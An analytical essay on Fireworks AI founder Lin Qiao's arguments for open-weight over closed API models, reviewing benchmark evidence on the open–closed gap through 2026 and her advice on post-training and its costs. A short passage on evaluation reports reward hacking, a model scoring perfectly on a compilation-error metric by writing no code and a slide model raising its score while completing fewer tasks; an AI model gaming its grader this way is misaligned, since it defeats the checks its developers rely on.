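# Lin Qiao's case for open-weight models over closed model APIs

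## Who Lin Qiao is and what she predicted in 2024

Lin Qiao is a computer scientist who led Meta's development of PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build their models. Since 2022 she has run Fireworks AI, a company that operates AI models for other businesses. In 2024 she began to argue publicly that freely downloadable models were catching up with the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers do not offer for download. By 2026 she was also arguing that a company should own and train its model instead of renting access to someone else's. These claims are separate. Even if downloadable models caught up completely, a business might still do better to rent, because running a model well takes money and engineers. A business might also gain from owning a model that is worse than the best in general but better at the one task the business needs it for.

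A language model depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers using large amounts of text, and inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Models read and write in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and providers usually bill by the token. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, within the terms of its licence. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from strictly open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. By that standard, Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight, though Qiao and her interviewers mostly say "open source".

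The developer of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Fireworks sells access to open-weight models through an API too. But unlike customers of a closed model, a customer who is unhappy with Fireworks can take the same weights to another provider.

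### From PyTorch to Fireworks

Qiao studied at Fudan University, earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and then worked at IBM and LinkedIn, according to Tyler Bordeaux's August 2026 company profile, *Fireworks AI*. According to TWIML AI's *Lin Qiao*, she worked at Meta from July 2015 to September 2022 and led more than 300 engineers by the end.

At Meta, Qiao inherited three separate frameworks: PyTorch for research, Caffe2 for phones and ONNX for servers. Researchers liked PyTorch because it was simple, but models written in it ran too slowly for products with billions of users. Her team first tried to join PyTorch's front end to the faster back ends of the other two, but decided this was harder than starting again and rewrote everything behind the front end. She had expected moving Meta's AI work onto PyTorch to take six months, but it took five years. When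 she left, the system was running more than five trillion inferences a day.

Qiao founded Fireworks with six others in September 2022 because she thought other companies would face the same difficulties but lack Meta's staff. They planned to build a cloud service for PyTorch in general. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the companies she was talking to asked for help with generative AI instead. In a November 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Compound AI + Open Source will beat Closed AI*, she recounts this change and explains that Fireworks chose to concentrate on inference because training grows with the number of researchers, while inference grows with the number of people using the products.

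Fireworks sells a service that runs and tunes open-weight models, including models that customers have made from them. It supplies the processors (GPUs), spreads requests across them, and rewrites low-level code so that answers come faster. Customers pay for what they use, measured in tokens or GPU time. A company that stays with GPT or Claude pays someone else, so Fireworks earns more when more companies decide that an open-weight model is good enough.

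Two of her long interviews that year also came from people with a stake in the company. Sequoia Capital, whose podcast carried the prediction below, had led a $52 million investment in Fireworks a month earlier, at a valuation of $552 million. Swyx, one of the hosts of Latent Space, said on air that he advises Fireworks. (By July 2026 the valuation stood at $17.5 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*.)

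### The commercial case in 2024

In Sequoia Capital's *Fireworks Founder Lin Qiao on How Fast Inference and Small Models Will Benefit Businesses*, published on 13 August 2024, Qiao described a path that she said most customers had followed. They started with OpenAI, because a start-up that does not yet know whether anyone wants its product should test the idea with the most capable model it can get. Once the product became popular, speed and cost became problems. People will not wait half a minute for a consumer product to reply, so latency, the delay between request and answer, could make it fail. Inference bills also grew with each new user, and a company that lost money on every request would, Qiao said, quickly go bankrupt as it grew. Her solution was to use a smaller model that answered faster and cost less.

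Raza Habib, a co-founder of the developer-tools company Humanloop, doubted that speed mattered so much. In an interview from the same period, *From PyTorch to Fireworks AI*, he suggested that someone who would otherwise pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars might happily wait a few minutes for an answer. Qiao agreed that plenty of work can run in the background, such as cleaning up an online shop's product catalogue. She said cost becomes the constraint there because the volume is so high.

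The code editor Cursor was one of her best-known customers. According to Bordeaux, Cursor reported about 1,000 tokens per second on Fireworks, some nine times the speed of its GPT-4-based approach. But Swyx remarked that Cursor users mostly chose closed models, and that he often used Anthropic's Sonnet. He assumed that Fireworks ran only Cursor's in-house models, which Qiao would not confirm. If he was right, a fast open-weight model had taken over particular jobs in Cursor, but its users still relied on closed models for the rest.

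Part of the price difference came from training costs rather than engineering. Qiao told Latent Space that closed developers have to recover the cost of training through what they charge for inference, whereas Fireworks bears no such cost for the models it serves. Swyx put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $4 billion, against $3 billion for training compute and $2 billion for inference compute. Fireworks keeps this advantage only as long as somebody else trains good models and gives them away. In 2024 the main company doing so was Meta, which Qiao named when Sequoia asked whom in AI she most admired. The last Meta model in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and all but one of the later entries come from Chinese developers.

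The other half of Qiao's case concerned training. Before generative AI, she argued, a company that wanted a model had to build one from scratch, which meant collecting huge amounts of data and hiring specialists, and only the largest technology firms could afford that. Foundation models, which are large models that a developer has already trained on much of the internet, removed the first and most expensive step. Companies then only had to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a modest set of examples to change how it behaves. She called this a "small data, small model problem". Some tasks, such as transcription and translation, needed no tuning. Others depended on a firm's own idea of a good answer. For example, an insurer may want its summaries in a particular template that a general model has not learned.

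Qiao acknowledged that this was difficult. A team has to collect examples from its live product, label them, choose among several tuning methods, test the result, and work out whether each failure calls for more data or a product decision. She told Habib that even a company that invests the time and hires the talent has no guarantee of success, and that many developers give up and rewrite their instructions to the model instead. Fireworks stood to profit from this difficulty, since it was preparing to sell a service that would automate much of the process. Ownership was not yet a major part of her pitch, but the headline of Fireworks AI's home page is now *Own your specialized intelligence*.

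### Convergence at the same size

All of this needed open-weight models good enough to build on, and Qiao told Sequoia Capital that they would be. Pat Grady, one of the hosts, asked whether closed models would always stay about six months ahead or whether open models would catch up. Qiao answered that open and closed models of the same size would converge in quality, especially between seven and 70 billion parameters, "or even within 100-billion model size". She offered to return to the podcast "after a couple of years", or about August 2026, to check the prediction.

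This prediction is much weaker than saying that open-weight models will match the best closed one. Larger models generally perform better than smaller ones built with the same methods, and a closed developer can go far past 100 billion parameters. For example, an open-weight and a closed model of 70 billion parameters might both score 80 on some test, while the closed developer also sells a much larger model that scores 90. Qiao's prediction would then be true, but the quality gap, meaning the distance between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, would still be ten points. The range she named also excluded the strongest open-weight models of the day, since Meta had released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a few weeks earlier.

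The prediction is also hard to test. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of their main closed models, so outsiders can compare the best open and closed models but can only guess which ones are similar in size. Qiao did not specify how to measure quality or how close two models must be to count as equal. She also did not address Grady's question about a time lag. According to the description of a 2026 episode of This Week in AI with Qiao and another founder, open models were on par with closed ones for everyday tasks and about six months behind on complex work.

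The weaker claim was enough for Fireworks. If open-weight and closed models of moderate size are equally good to begin with, a customer gains most by adapting one to its own task, and Qiao doubted that OpenAI, with its mission of building artificial general intelligence, wanted to do that for thousands of businesses. She claimed that many more people work on adapting open-weight models, not that those models are easier to adapt. Her argument assumes that a moderate-sized model can do the job once tuned. Price cuts by OpenAI also weaken the cost argument for switching, whatever happens to quality. Sonya Huang, Grady's co-host, pointed out that OpenAI kept lowering its API prices, and Qiao agreed that the company was moving towards smaller and cheaper models.

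### Looser versions and early objections

Qiao made the claim to Habib without the condition about size, saying that the gap was closing and that "Phi-2 is almost on par" with the best closed models. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because Phi-2 is a 2023 Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, well below her own size range, and was nowhere near as capable as the leading closed models of 2024. However, the transcript is rough and the preceding sentence is about Llama 3.1, so she may well have said "405B", the large Llama model, which would make the remark reasonable for its time. Either way, she was comparing open models with the best closed models, which she did not do in the Sequoia prediction.

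Qiao explained her prediction in the interview by arguing that a closed developer's lead comes from training techniques and data. She said techniques spread because researchers move between laboratories, and data differs little because developers all collect it from the same internet and buy it from the same suppliers. She allowed two exceptions, since someone might discover a new model architecture and some companies hold large private data collections that others cannot get.

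Habib questioned the second exception. He said Bloomberg had trained a language model on its own financial data, and GPT-4 then beat it even on finance. Qiao replied that companies should leave building general-purpose models to the model developers, since any such model loses its value within weeks, and should tune the current one for their own field. That is sensible advice about where to spend money, but it does not settle whether the next general model will overtake the tuned one too, which was Habib's point.

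They also disagreed about whether small models are easier to tune than large ones, though neither cited a measurement. Qiao compared tuning a small model to steering a tugboat and tuning a large one to steering a cruise ship. Habib's intuition was that large models learn new concepts more readily, and that small ones are more prone to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Qiao answered that a business usually wants one narrow task done well, and that a team can run many more experiments on a small model in the same time.

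In their written introduction to the Latent Space interview, the hosts recalled an earlier guest, from the AI-testing company Braintrust, who thought that adoption of open models had gone badly because their market share was shrinking, even though use was growing in absolute terms. The hosts wrote that Qiao "would wholly disagree", but her answers in the interview were about quality, and she offered no figures on share. Open models could improve in quality without gaining share, since buyers may stay with a familiar API long after an equal alternative exists. Still, if open-weight models really were nearly as good and much cheaper, one would expect their share to rise eventually, so the guest's point counts more against the commercial half of her case than against the technical half.

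She expected the quality gap between open and closed models to shrink until there was "not much difference". Alessio, the other host, objected that it had just widened. He thought Llama 3.1 had brought open models level, but then OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. He asked whether catching up would now take months, and Qiao gave no number. She said that open models already equalled or beat closed ones in some areas, including coding and function calling (choosing which outside software to use for a request), and that many specialist models would outdo one generalist, as specialists do in human society. She returned to the theme a month later in Unsupervised Learning's *Fireworks CEO Lin Qiao on Why There Won't be a Single Model* (2024).

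Swyx thought this went against the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power eventually tend to beat systems built around expert knowledge. Specialist models win for a while, Swyx said, until someone trains a model ten times larger. He called this the core debate and said he had not made up his mind. Qiao replied that developers were running out of fresh training data, so further gains would come from using more computation for inference, which was what Fireworks did best. The company was about to launch f1, its answer to o1, built on existing open models. But o1, the model that had shown how much extra inference could improve results, was closed, and the best-known open-weight response came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025.

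## Has the quality gap closed? The record of 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models improved greatly in the two years after Qiao's prediction, but so did closed ones. In most measurements during 2026, the best open-weight models were two to eight months behind the best closed ones. This gap has not shrunk steadily since 2024.

The models behind the claim also changed, from Llama and those of the French company Mistral to Chinese models: DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 that July, Z.ai's GLM-5 in February 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. R1 drew the most attention, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from August 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. (In an agentic task, a model works through many steps using software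 tools.) For Qiao's customers, this may matter more than how long open models take to match closed ones, because a company needs a model that can do its job, and that isn't always the best one available.

### Why Qiao expects convergence

In an interview with theCUBE after Fireworks raised $250 million in 2025, Qiao condensed her 2024 explanation into two factors that decide a model's quality, data and the training algorithm. She said that developers use the same public data and the same labelling companies, which supply examples that people have written or graded, and that because researchers move around, there is "not much secret sauce remaining". In a 2025 interview with Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post, she applied the argument to R1, Kimi K2 and GLM. She noted that Chinese laboratories often had fewer powerful chips, and she took their results as a sign of convergence.

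Qiao's two factors do not include computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and K2.5 reached 148 nearly six months later, in January 2026. More computation does not guarantee a better model. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored only 147. These results give Qiao some reason to play down computing power, although it may matter more for reaching a level first than for catching up later.

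Access to training data is also less equal than Qiao suggests. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a large labelling company, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* (2026). If one developer can buy nearly half of a supplier, its rivals cannot count on equal access. Qiao told Se that developers increasingly use large models to generate training data for smaller ones, and that this takes a lot of capital. The need for capital favours the richest laboratories, most of which sell closed models.

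A laboratory can also distill a rival's closed model by training its own model to imitate the rival's answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results at exploiting software flaws. Neither establishes how much Moonshot copied. But if copying explains much of open-weight models' progress, they could stay close behind closed models without catching up, because an imitator needs a better model to imitate. Closed developers could also try to stop the copying, whereas they can do little about researchers changing jobs.

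### The claim of parity in January 2026

Qiao made her strongest claim about the quality gap in an opinion piece of 22 January 2026, *Renting Intelligence is a Losing Game; Successful Enterprises Will Own It* (Qiao, 2026). She listed three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2, among those that "now match closed models in capability", but named no benchmark or closed model.

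If she meant the best closed models, she was wrong. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scores 146.5, while GPT-5.2, released six weeks before her article, scores 153.7. Both Chinese models score slightly below OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. The margins of error are several points wide, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American ones. A weaker version of the claim holds up. K2 Thinking has the same score as GPT-5 mini, a cheaper closed model, and many businesses use models of that class.

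She was more careful in *90% of The World's Data is Private*, a 2026 episode of the SuperDataScience podcast, where she said that open and closed models were converging and that "2026 is the year that that convergence will become more prominent". She also called public benchmarks "fully saturated", meaning that the leading models all now score too high for the results to help a customer choose. This is a problem for her argument, since two models that both score 98 percent on an easy test may differ widely on a harder one.

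### How long the delay was in 2026

Epoch measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the best open-weight scores with those closed models reached earlier. In October 2025 it found an average delay of three months, or about seven points. In May 2026 it found a delay of four months, or eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this measure, the gap had widened slightly, although Qiao expected convergence to show in 2026.

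Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and covered the whole period since Qiao's prediction. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights came out. The delay was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3 from November 2026. K3.1 Pro's delay is the shortest of the four, but only a week shorter than Llama's in 2024.

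CAISI runs its own selection of tests in mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity, some of them unpublished. To test GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI tends to find longer delays, as do tests limited to cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported such tests for Epoch, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) summarised others by Britain's AI Security Institute.

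| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Best open-weight models | 4–7 months |
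| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models tested | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The last row shows how much the gap depends on when it is measured. An open-weight model is closest to the frontier on the day of its release, then falls further behind until a better one replaces it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the gap "resets every release cycle". On 1 September 2026 Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, which now combines ten tests of office work, coding, science and other skills. Franzen reported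 in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index in October. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests in between, which may account for part of the swing.

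Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six. He thought the gap was fewer months than before, but that each month now brought more progress ("the months are denser now"). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities lag. Similarly, Qiao told Se in 2025 that text models were converging but that closed models led in voice, vision and video.

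### Tests of real work

Open-weight models do best on public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a public set of school competition problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5, and 75.3 against 81.0 on a public set of real software bugs. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and pass hidden checks.

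Amazon found a similar pattern with tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design, which it keeps out of training data. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark. On Amazon's private tasks, Opus scored 85.3, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, and Ergo, the open-weight model Amazon was launching, scored 65.4. Amazon may have had a motive to make Kimi look weak, but it had little reason to inflate Opus's score. Both open-weight models did beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models, which is consistent with open-weight models trailing closed ones by some months.

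Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well to unfamiliar work. This explanation suits Anthropic, the closed developer he co-founded. The private tests from CAISI and Amazon support him, but another private test does not. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a set of realistic office tasks, such as producing spreadsheets and presentations, whose files are entirely private. Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1543, just behind Claude Fable 5 on 1574 and well ahead of Opus 4.8. Kimi K2.6, released three months earlier, had only 816. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

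Fireworks's own engineers still use a closed model for part of their work. Fireworks AI's *Introducing FireRouter with Opus* (September 2026) describes a service that divides coding work among Claude Opus 5.5 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. For each request, the service estimates how well each model would do and what it would cost, including the cost of switching, because a new model has to process the earlier conversation again.

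For more than a month the company randomly assigned its own coding sessions to FireRouter or to Opus alone. It reports that the average cost of a session fell from $15.36 to $6.63, a saving of 57 percent, give or take 19 percentage points. FireRouter succeeded on 78.7 percent of the graded requests and Opus on 80.2 percent. The grading considered whether the work was complete and correct and whether the user had to make corrections.

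Fireworks does not give results for GLM-5.3 alone, or the share of requests that went to Opus, so the trial cannot show how close the open-weight models came to Opus on their own. The company could have dropped Opus and saved more if they had matched it at everything. But the small loss of accuracy suggests that the quality gap matters mainly on harder requests. The company says much of this coding was routine, so a business with harder problems would probably save less.

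### Models of the same size

Qiao's 2024 prediction was about open and closed models of equal size, mainly between seven and 70 billion parameters. Results from frontier models provide little evidence for or against it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times the top of her range, so the strongest open-weight models came close to the closed leaders partly by growing very large. Most closed developers keep their models' sizes secret, so K3 can't be compared with a closed model known to be the same size.

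Size has also become harder to define. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so whether it falls within Qiao's range depends on which number is used. It scores 145.8 on Epoch's index, almost the same as GPT-5 mini, which came out a few weeks later. This fits her prediction if the two models are similar in size, but OpenAI has not said how large GPT-5 mini is.

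Small open-weight models have improved. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. But that compares small models with older large ones, not with closed models of the same size. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one server scored ten points below. The prediction about models of the same size is therefore plausible but unproven. Customers who want the small, cheap models that Qiao recommended in 2024 face a much larger quality gap than the headlines about Kimi suggest.

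### Who will keep releasing weights

Qiao's argument depends on laboratories that pay to train models and then give them away. When Se asked her about Meta's growing caution in 2025, she said the company had not made a final decision and was weighing revenue from its products against support for the wider Llama ecosystem. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights and offered API access only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) considered even more closed than its rivals' paid models. Four months later Meta partly reversed course, releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models for laptops, and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). The open version of Muse Spark scored 28.1 on Amazon's private tasks, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

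Chinese developers do not release everything either. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Qiao told Se that publishing a strong model improves a developer's reputation, but that is a weaker reason to publish for a company that customers already know than for a newcomer. Licences have tightened too. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 and the open Muse Spark both require companies that sell inference to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Fireworks sells inference, so such terms could erode the advantage Qiao claimed for it in 2024, that it did not have to recover training costs.

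Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but at its release it was 175 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro. For now, the case for convergence depends mostly on Chinese laboratories, which may soon have less computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such centres abroad without importing them.

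The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If no other laboratory released a better open-weight model, one that started 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, would be about 14 months behind after a year. DeepSeek, Z.ai or Amazon might well release a better one before then. But if Moonshot's expectation is right, Qiao's explanation of what makes a model good should include computing power as well as data and algorithms.

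## Why Qiao says companies should train their own models

Qiao argues that closed developers train on public text and data they buy, while most of the world's data sits inside companies. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own data can therefore teach it things no closed model has learned, and rivals without that data cannot copy the result. Her case does not require open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. TWIML's *Closing the Loop Between AI Training and Inference with Lin Qiao* describes companies training their own models as a shift from treating models as commodities to treating them as core product assets.

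### Private data and the complaints about closed APIs

Qiao told SuperDataScience that more than 90 percent of data is private. She gave no source, and volume is a poor measure of value. A company's server logs, for example, may take up far more space than its contracts but be much less useful for training a model. But her argument depends only on some private data being useful and out of closed developers' reach. She mostly has in mind data from people using a product, who correct some answers and ignore others. The company can then train on the record of what they did. She called a model that keeps learning this way "autonomous intelligence", and she expects millions of specialized models, one for each use of each application.

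She also thinks companies need this protection more than they used to. She told an audience of founders in 2026 that coding agents can now copy an application from a screenshot but cannot copy a model trained on data they have never seen.

The weak point in this argument is that a closed model can use private data without having trained on it. A law firm can include a contract in its request to GPT or Claude. Training gives an advantage only where a company's knowledge won't fit in a prompt, such as thousands of small judgements about which answers were good. Qiao went further in her January 2026 op-ed, writing that generic models will never solve domain-specific problems, "no matter how large they get". Results from her customers contradict this. For example, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Cursor's specialized model on work from Cursor's own engineers.

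Training can also work without private customer data. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, worked with Fireworks to train Kimi K3 into a research model called Tenet, using synthetic, public and expert-written material but no customer data. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as K3 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of nine percentage points, and came second overall. The data company Mercor helped to build the expert material, and a rival could presumably commission something similar. In another experiment, closer to what Qiao describes, Harvey and the start-up Engram trained a small Qwen model on the files of an invented law firm. This raised the model's task completion rate by nearly 10 percent and cut its token use by 58 percent.

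The op-ed also lists complaints about closed APIs. Companies tune their prompts to one model's quirks, then the vendor updates the model and results shift in ways the customer can't explain. The vendor also sees how the customer's business works from every request, and the bill grows with use. Owning the weights solves the first problem, because the model changes only when its owner changes it, but it solves the others only partly. A company that runs its model on Fireworks still sends its requests to someone else's machines and still pays more as its traffic grows, though at a lower price per token.

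### Which method fixes which fault

Qiao explained how to train a model in Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, a talk to about 80 founders and AI leaders from Sequoia's portfolio companies. The transcript is undated, but Sonya Huang said in her opening speech, Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence*, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had led a campaign for open-weight models "just last week". Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported Jensen Huang's open letter on 24 July 2026, so the talk took place in the week of 27 July.

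Qiao said everyone should start with prompting, because a team can test a new prompt in minutes. After that, the right method depends on what the model is getting wrong.

If the assistant doesn't know the current terms of a policy, the insurer needs retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the insurer's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This involves no training, so the assistant can use a policy that changed this morning.

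If the assistant knows the facts but writes summaries in the wrong format, the insurer can use supervised fine-tuning. Staff collect requests paired with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Qiao said this takes a few hours.

Sometimes the format is right but staff still prefer one style of answer to another. Preference tuning trains the model on their choices between answers, or on their thumbs up and thumbs down. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

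If the assistant is bad at a task, such as spotting suspicious claims, Qiao recommends reinforcement fine-tuning. The model tries the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. If four attempts score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training makes the behaviour in the attempt that scored 6 more likely and the behaviour in the one that scored 2 less likely. The grader can be code or another model with a list of criteria. Harvey's lists average 50 pass-or-fail items per task.

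Finally, a model may do the job well but too slowly or expensively. Distillation then trains a smaller model to imitate it.

Qiao told SuperDataScience that a company can combine these methods in a sequence she calls "small, big, small". The team first trains a small model, which is quick and cheap, to test its data. If quality doesn't improve, the team fixes the data and tries again. It then trains the largest model it can on the cleaned data and distills the result into a small model that can answer in real time. The model can stay large if it is for an agent that works for hours in the background. The sequence is a change from 2024, when Qiao called customisation a "small data, small model problem". Cursor and Harvey both started from models with more than a trillion parameters.

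She told the founders that companies can waste a lot of time and money on training. Many collect too much poor data, when the people who run the product should choose good examples. Many also judge results by feel. They need an evaluation, which is a fixed set of tasks with a repeatable way to score the answers.

Even a precise score can mislead. In one case Qiao described, a model had to write code with as few compilation errors as possible, and it got a perfect score by writing no code. A better grader would also have checked that the program did its job. Fireworks had a subtler version of this problem while training a model to make slides for Genspark, a company that sells AI office tools. Fireworks AI's *Gen-1 Slides* reports that the total score rose because the slides looked better, while the model was completing fewer of its tasks.

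The software that trains a model can also do arithmetic slightly differently from the software that serves it to customers, so quality may drop at launch. Qiao acknowledged to SuperDataScience that specializing a model in one kind of work may make it worse at others. Harvey checked for this and found that Tenet kept its general legal knowledge, but did not report tests outside law.

### When training pays for itself

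Qiao told the founders that post-training can cut the cost of running a model by a factor of five to ten. One of them asked whether the saving justified the initial investment and the maintenance, and she answered without giving a figure for either. The table shows why those two costs matter, using invented figures of $600,000 for training and $40,000 a month for maintenance, which is mostly engineers' time.

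| Monthly API bill | Reduction in running cost | New running cost | Saving after upkeep | Time to recover $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Tenfold | $20,000 | $140,000 | 4.3 months |
| $200,000 | Fivefold | $40,000 | $120,000 | 5 months |
| $200,000 | Half | $100,000 | $60,000 | 10 months |
| $40,000 | Fivefold | $8,000 | −$8,000 | Never |

A tenfold saving recoups the cost of training less than a month sooner than a fivefold saving. The size of the original bill matters much more. With a fivefold saving, a company that spends less than $50,000 a month on a closed API wouldn't save enough to cover the upkeep of its own model. The $600,000 estimate for training isn't too high for a large model. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 processors for two months, or roughly 220,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost $1.1 million before paying staff or experts.

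This supports Qiao's advice to wait for product-market fit, the point at which a product has clearly found customers who want it. She told start-ups to begin with the best closed models, as she had in 2024. At that stage a company's API bill is still small, and the company has little useful data because few people use its product. She also encouraged the founders to experiment early, which is compatible with waiting if the experiments are cheap.

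Sequoia, which has invested in both Fireworks and some of its customers, doesn't recommend that companies own every model they use. Sequoia's Sonya Huang said companies still mostly rent the models behind coding agents, where quality matters most, but own the ones that autocomplete code, which have to be fast and handle huge numbers of requests.

### What customers have achieved

Qiao's only evidence from a broad group of companies is an IBM survey cited in her op-ed. In it, 51 percent of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return on their investment, compared with about 40 percent of the others. This correlation doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, because companies with good engineers may be more likely both to use open-source tools and to succeed with AI. Open-source AI tools are also a much broader category than models that companies train themselves.

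The rest of her evidence comes from successful customers that she or Fireworks chose to present. Fireworks does not say how many customers started training a model and gave up, so these cases show that training can succeed but not how often it does.

Cursor is the best-documented example. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, into a coding model. Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. Fireworks ran the model while it attempted these tasks, and Cursor controlled the training. The team tested the model on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its own engineers' work. These tasks have short, vague instructions and typically require changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two common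 public benchmarks.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 (Moonshot reports 73.0) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 improved greatly on Cursor's own kind of work, passing Opus and nearly reaching GPT-5.4, but on the public benchmark it barely beat Moonshot's reported score for the base model. One would expect this pattern from specialization, though Cursor designed both the training and the private test. The team also reports that Composer 2 was much cheaper to run than the leading closed models.

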